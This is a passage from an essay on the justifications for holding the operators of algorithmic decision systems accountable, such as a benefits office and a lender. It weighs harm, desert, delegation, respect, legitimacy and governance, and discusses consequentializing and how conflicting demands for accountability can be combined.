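American law gives these authors a motive to count so many things as harm. In 2016 and 2021 the Supreme Court held that people who sue in federal court need a concrete injury, even if Congress has given them a right to sue without one. Claimants therefore look for any loss that a judge will accept. iPhone users who objected to apps collecting their data without consent met this requirement by arguing that the transmissions drained their batteries. Citron and Solove call this a legal fiction, because the users' concern was not the battery. A requirement of harm can also make a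 duty unenforceable. When a Pennsylvania transport authority failed to tell rejected job applicants about their legal rights, a court ruled that this had not injured them because they had known enough about their rights to sue, reasoning that would bar a claim by anyone who knew enough to bring one.

Citron and Solove would require harm only when the aim of a lawsuit is compensation. They think harm is irrelevant when the aim is to deter companies or put something right. An applicant could then get a court order for the reasons behind a refusal without showing that not knowing them had harmed her. Justice Clarence Thomas, who dissented in the 2021 case, pointed out that when the United States was founded, a landowner could sue a trespasser without proving any loss. That rule would have covered the stranger who napped in someone else's bed.

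If insults, lost control and unexplained decisions all count as harms, the claim that accountability is only about minimising harm is true but no longer excludes anything. One councillor may want an audit, another a letter for every applicant, and a third a penalty for the manager. Under this broad definition, all three would be minimising harm, but they would still disagree as much as before about what to do.

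The councillors would also have no way to settle the disagreement. Suppose an advice desk costing £50,000 a year would explain all 3,000 refusals. The desk would prevent £30,000 of harm if each unexplained refusal counts as £10 of harm, and £300,000 if each counts as £100, so whether it is worth the money depends on which figure they choose. They can easily price a wrongful refusal at £1,500, because that is what the applicant loses. But to price an unexplained one, they would have to decide how much it matters that the office gives people reasons, which is what they disagree about.

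If "harm" means only ordinary losses, such as those of money, health or liberty, the claim that the justifications reduce to harm does rule something out, but it is not true of all of them. Much of the case for accountability is still about harm in this sense. However, the flat owner's claim on a manager she knows to be honest does not depend on any such loss. Neither does the case for questioning a reckless official who happened to cause no harm, or for giving applicants a tribunal that they will never need.

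One compromise is to count an insult as a harm only when it does damage. Diberardino and colleagues describe a medical system that does not explain its results. Many patients may be unaffected, but a patient who has faced discrimination from doctors may feel dismissed again and stop following the treatment. That is an ordinary harm, and Hoffmann's term is useful if it draws attention to such cases. As a complete theory, though, the compromise makes the duty depend on how easily the applicant is hurt. The office would owe nothing to a confident woman who was not bothered by its silence, or to someone who had learned to expect contempt.

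### Restating duties as values to promote

Philosophers have a more general technique for absorbing rival views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains that to "consequentialize" a moral theory is to rank outcomes so that the acts with the best outcomes are exactly those that are right according to the theory. Take the view that people must obey the Ten Commandments because God wills it. A consequentialist can reach the same verdicts by ranking every outcome in which the agent breaks a commandment below every outcome in which he does not. Lying is still wrong, but because of how its outcome ranks rather than because God forbids it.

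A harm minimiser could likewise count each breach of the duty to give an account as a bad outcome, whether or not it led to any loss, and try to keep the number of breaches as low as possible.

This simple version changes the verdict in some cases. Suppose a woman asks the benefits office why it refused her. An honest answer would reveal that another agency supplied her bank records. The head of that agency wants to keep this secret, so he offers to give two of his own applicants the reasons he has been withholding from them if the office refuses to answer her. The harm minimiser should accept, because one person would be denied an account instead of two. Someone who bases accountability on delegation or respect should decline, because the office owes this woman an answer even if refusing her would get answers for other people.

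The Encyclopedia describes a similar case, in which Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking one of his own. On the common-sense view, he should keep his promise. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, notes that Robert Nozick called the opposite view a "utilitarianism of rights". On that view, an official should violate one person's right if this prevents two other violations.

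The woman's complaint would be weaker if all three people had applied to the same office and it had time for either one long interview or two short ones. They would then have equal claims on its time, and the office would not be using its silence towards her to get answers for the others.

Consequentialists usually repair the restatement by letting the ranking vary from one agent to another. The benefits office then ranks its own failure to answer as worse than two failures elsewhere, so it should reject the deal. The other agency likewise gives priority to its own applicants. Brown objects that the two agencies now have different aims, which abandons the idea of a single good that everyone ought to promote. Howard disagrees, arguing in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* that a shared account of value is consistent with limits on what each agent may do. Even if Howard is right,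 the result would disappoint a harm minimiser who hoped to add up harms across people and choose the smallest total.

Brown argues that some duties resist restatement altogether, including duties to do well enough. To adapt one of Brown's examples, suppose the office must give an explanation at least 80% as good as the best one it could offer, and that we can score explanations for quality:

| Options open to the office | Lowest acceptable score | Acceptable | Not acceptable |
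|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting (120), phone call (100), letter (80) | 96 | Meeting, phone call | Letter |
| Phone call (100), letter (80), web page (60) | 80 | Phone call, letter | Web page |

A consequentialist needs one ranking that fits both rows, but no ranking can. The call must rank above the letter in the first row, where only the call is right, and equal to it in the second, where both are right. Yet the duty makes sense, and a legal duty to give "meaningful" information could easily take this form.

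Even if a consequentialist could restate every plausible duty in terms of harm, that would not make harm more basic than respect, because a Kantian can also restate duties in terms of respect. The Encyclopedia calls this "Kantianizing". For example, a Kantian can say that an office that ignores preventable errors fails to respect the people who lose money, and so recommend the same audits as a harm minimiser. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* argues that whether we can restate a theory matters less than whether we should.

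There is sometimes a practical reason to restate a duty in terms of outcomes. Seth Lazar, who holds that power must be legitimate as well as beneficial, has restated his own duty-based moral theory as a ranking of outcomes to apply it to decisions under uncertainty. A council could similarly budget a cost of £100 for each unexplained refusal, provided that nobody mistook the figure for the reason the office should explain its refusals.

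### What each justification supports

For each justification, the table shows who would receive the account, what standard they would judge it by, and how and when the actor would give it.

| Justification | Forum for the benefits office | Forum for the lender | Standard | Mechanism | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm minimisation | Auditor | Financial regulator | Expected losses, set against the cost of checking | Audit, appeal, compensation | Before launch, then as often as the risk warrants |
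| Desert | Disciplinary tribunal | Court or regulator | What the person did, knew and intended | Inquiry | After suspected wrongdoing |
| Delegation | Council and citizens | Investors | What the principal wants | Report, followed by questions | Regularly, even if nothing has gone wrong |
| Respect | The applicant | The applicant, if she cannot easily do without the loan | Reasons she can understand and use | Explanation, appeal | At the time of the decision |
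| Legitimate power | Citizens, elected bodies and a tribunal | Regulator, or the public if all lenders use one score | Proper authority, limits and publicly acceptable grounds | Public justification of the system, right of challenge | Before adoption and whenever someone challenges it |
| Assurance | Independent checker who reports to applicants | Independent checker who reports to borrowers | Published claims about the model | Published audit | Before people have to rely on it |
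| Governance | Inspectorate | Regulator | The rules in force | Records, inspections, penalties | Continuous records, periodic inspections |

Every justification in the table depends on records of what the model did and who approved it, so a council can insist on good records before it decides which justifications to accept. The justifications differ in their other requirements, including timing. An inquiry that takes two years to establish what the manager knew may still finish in time to discipline him, but it is far too late to help an applicant who is behind on her rent.

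### Where the demands conflict

Kaminski combines individual rights with regulation of whole systems because no single approach serves all three of her rationales. She would regulate systems through what she calls collaborative governance, in which public authorities and private companies share the work of making and applying the rules. She argues that this arrangement will fail unless the companies also answer to the public and to the people affected.

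The two approaches can help each other. Kaminski suggests that people may find one person's story of discrimination easier to accept than an agency's statistics, and that such stories can influence later decisions about regulation. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR*, Kaminski and Malgieri (2019) want companies to produce "multi-layered explanations" from the impact assessments that the law already requires. The benefits office could use one assessment both to explain the model to the council and to draft the reasons it gives applicants.

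Kaminski also expects the two approaches to conflict at times. They compete for money and staff, and a model that the office can explain to applicants may be less accurate than one it cannot explain.

Blaming people for mistakes can also conflict with learning from those mistakes. Suppose a caseworker realises that the model misreads part-time wages and that she has signed 40 refusals because of it. The office needs her to report this at once, but if she expects a disciplinary hearing, she has a strong reason to keep quiet. The council could promise not to punish honest mistakes that staff report themselves, while still punishing spite and recklessness. That would help, but she cannot be sure that a tribunal would believe her mistake was honest. A broader promise would lead more staff to come forward, but it would also let more people escape penalties they deserve.

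Flinders (2023), in *Loss of Balance?*, thinks modern politics handles this conflict badly. He describes a style of "Gotcha!" accountability that aims to bring someone down rather than to find out what happened and how to prevent it. Officials become defensive and avoid risks, and individuals take the blame for faults that often lie in the system. Flinders also suspects that hostile scrutiny gives people a distorted picture of government, which might help explain why public confidence has fallen while accountability has grown. He first made this argument in 2011. In reply, the political scientist Yannis Papadopoulos objected that Flinders had suggested that the media have this effect without demonstrating it. Philip Tetlock, who with Jennifer Lerner had reviewed the experiments on accountability, doubted that well-meant pleas for moderation would curb the excesses.

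If Flinders is right, scrutiny can also conflict with reassurance. Inspectors might find 20 wrongful refusals among 10,000 decisions, an error rate of 0.2%. If newspapers then interviewed the families, readers might trust the office less than that rate warrants. Someone who mainly wants people to use the service would prefer inspectors to publicise their findings less. O'Neill would not, because she wants trust to follow the evidence, though she could reasonably ask the newspapers to print the error rate beside the interviews. The conflict is therefore most serious for people who value trust whether or not an office has earned it.

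An organisation may also fail because people expect different kinds of accountability from it. *Pathologies of Accountability* (Koppell, 2005) calls this "multiple accountabilities disorder" and distinguishes five meanings of accountability: transparency, liability, controllability, responsibility and responsiveness. Suppose the council orders the benefits office to use the strict fraud setting, the law requires it to consider each applicant's circumstances, and applicants want quick decisions. The office is controllable if it obeys the council, responsible if it keeps to the law, and responsive if it gives applicants what they want. The manager may not have enough staff to do all three. Koppell's own case is ICANN, the organisation that administers the internet's domain names, whose leaders struggled with conflicting expectations during its first four years.

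Koppell's case covers only one young organisation, so it cannot show how common the disorder is. Some of the friction is also deliberate, because a single overseer might miss an abuse or excuse it. But the case is still a good reason not to create a separate forum for every row of the table. An older remedy is to send most questions through one person. Walter Bagehot, whom Flinders cites, thought in 1867 that making ministers answer to Parliament for their departments also protected public offices from Parliament's "incessant tyranny". A council could likewise question the manager and let the caseworkers do their work.

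### Three ways to combine the reasons

People who call for more accountability usually take its goals for granted and disguise the tensions between them, according to *The Concept(s) of Accountability* (2016). A council that wanted to be more open about these tensions could look for one value behind all the justifications, weigh several values against one another, or use different values to answer different questions.

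If all the justifications rested on a single value, every conflict between them would be a question of how best to serve it. Harm cannot be that value, because it is either too narrow or too elastic. Equal standing looks more promising, but it faces a similar problem. People who can demand reasons, dismiss their agents and challenge officials are nobody's inferiors, and Darwall treats even blame as a demand that one equal makes of another. However, a woman who lets her flat through a manager is already in the stronger position, since she can dismiss him, and he owes her an account because the flat is hers. A defender could reply that he fails to treat her as an equal if he withholds information about her own property. But then every failure to give people what they are due would be a failure of equality, and equal standing would be as elastic as harm.

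Weighing several independent values is closer to how councils reason, and it makes them admit what they are giving up. The main objection is that the values have no common scale. Two councillors who agree that both lost money and unexplained refusals matter will still disagree about the £50,000 advice desk if one values an explanation at £10 and the other at £100. A councillor who has already made up her mind can also choose the weights that support her decision.

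Judgements about clear cases limit this freedom only slightly. Hardly anyone would let a family suffer an eviction that costs it £50,000 so that 20 people could get a fuller letter, which suggests that the letter is worth less than £2,500 to each of them. Few would let a clerk withhold a one-sentence reason to save the office a penny either, which suggests that the reason is worth more than a penny. Most real budget decisions fall between those limits.

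Using different justifications to answer different questions would avoid some of the weighing. Rawls and Hart separated the reason for having punishment from the rules about whom to punish, and a council could do something similar. It would use legitimacy and respect to decide whether the office must give an account at all. It would decide who may ask for one on the basis of delegation and the fact that a decision is about a particular person. It would use harm and cost to decide how the office gives the account, including how often to audit the model and how long to spend on each explanation. Desert would restrict penalties to people at fault.

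This gives plausible results for the benefits office. If its model were flawless, the office would still have to answer citizens and any applicant who asked, but a public statement and one-sentence replies would be enough. If the model wrongly refused 2% of applicants, the office would owe answers to the same people and would also need an audit.

The lender's case shows that the division cannot be strict. If refused applicants can easily go elsewhere, legitimacy and respect give them only a weak claim, and the main reason to make the lender answer to anyone outside the firm is that its model might cause losses. So harm helps to determine whether the lender must give an account, as well as how. Respect also affects how an account is given. The cheapest way for the benefits office to reduce losses might be to spend its whole budget on audits and put a general notice on its website, but that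 would leave an applicant who asked about her own case without an answer. If respect rules that out, the council has to weigh respect against cost after all.

A guaranteed minimum would leave the council with less to weigh. Whatever the error rate, it could promise every applicant a short, true reason on request and access to someone who can reverse a mistake. It could then decide everything else by expected losses. But it would still have to choose the minimum. If all 3,000 refused applicants asked for a reason, spending ten minutes on each reply instead of one would take another 450 hours a year, or a little over a quarter of a full-time post. The council would have to decide whether fuller answers were worth more than other uses of those hours, such as rechecking refusals.
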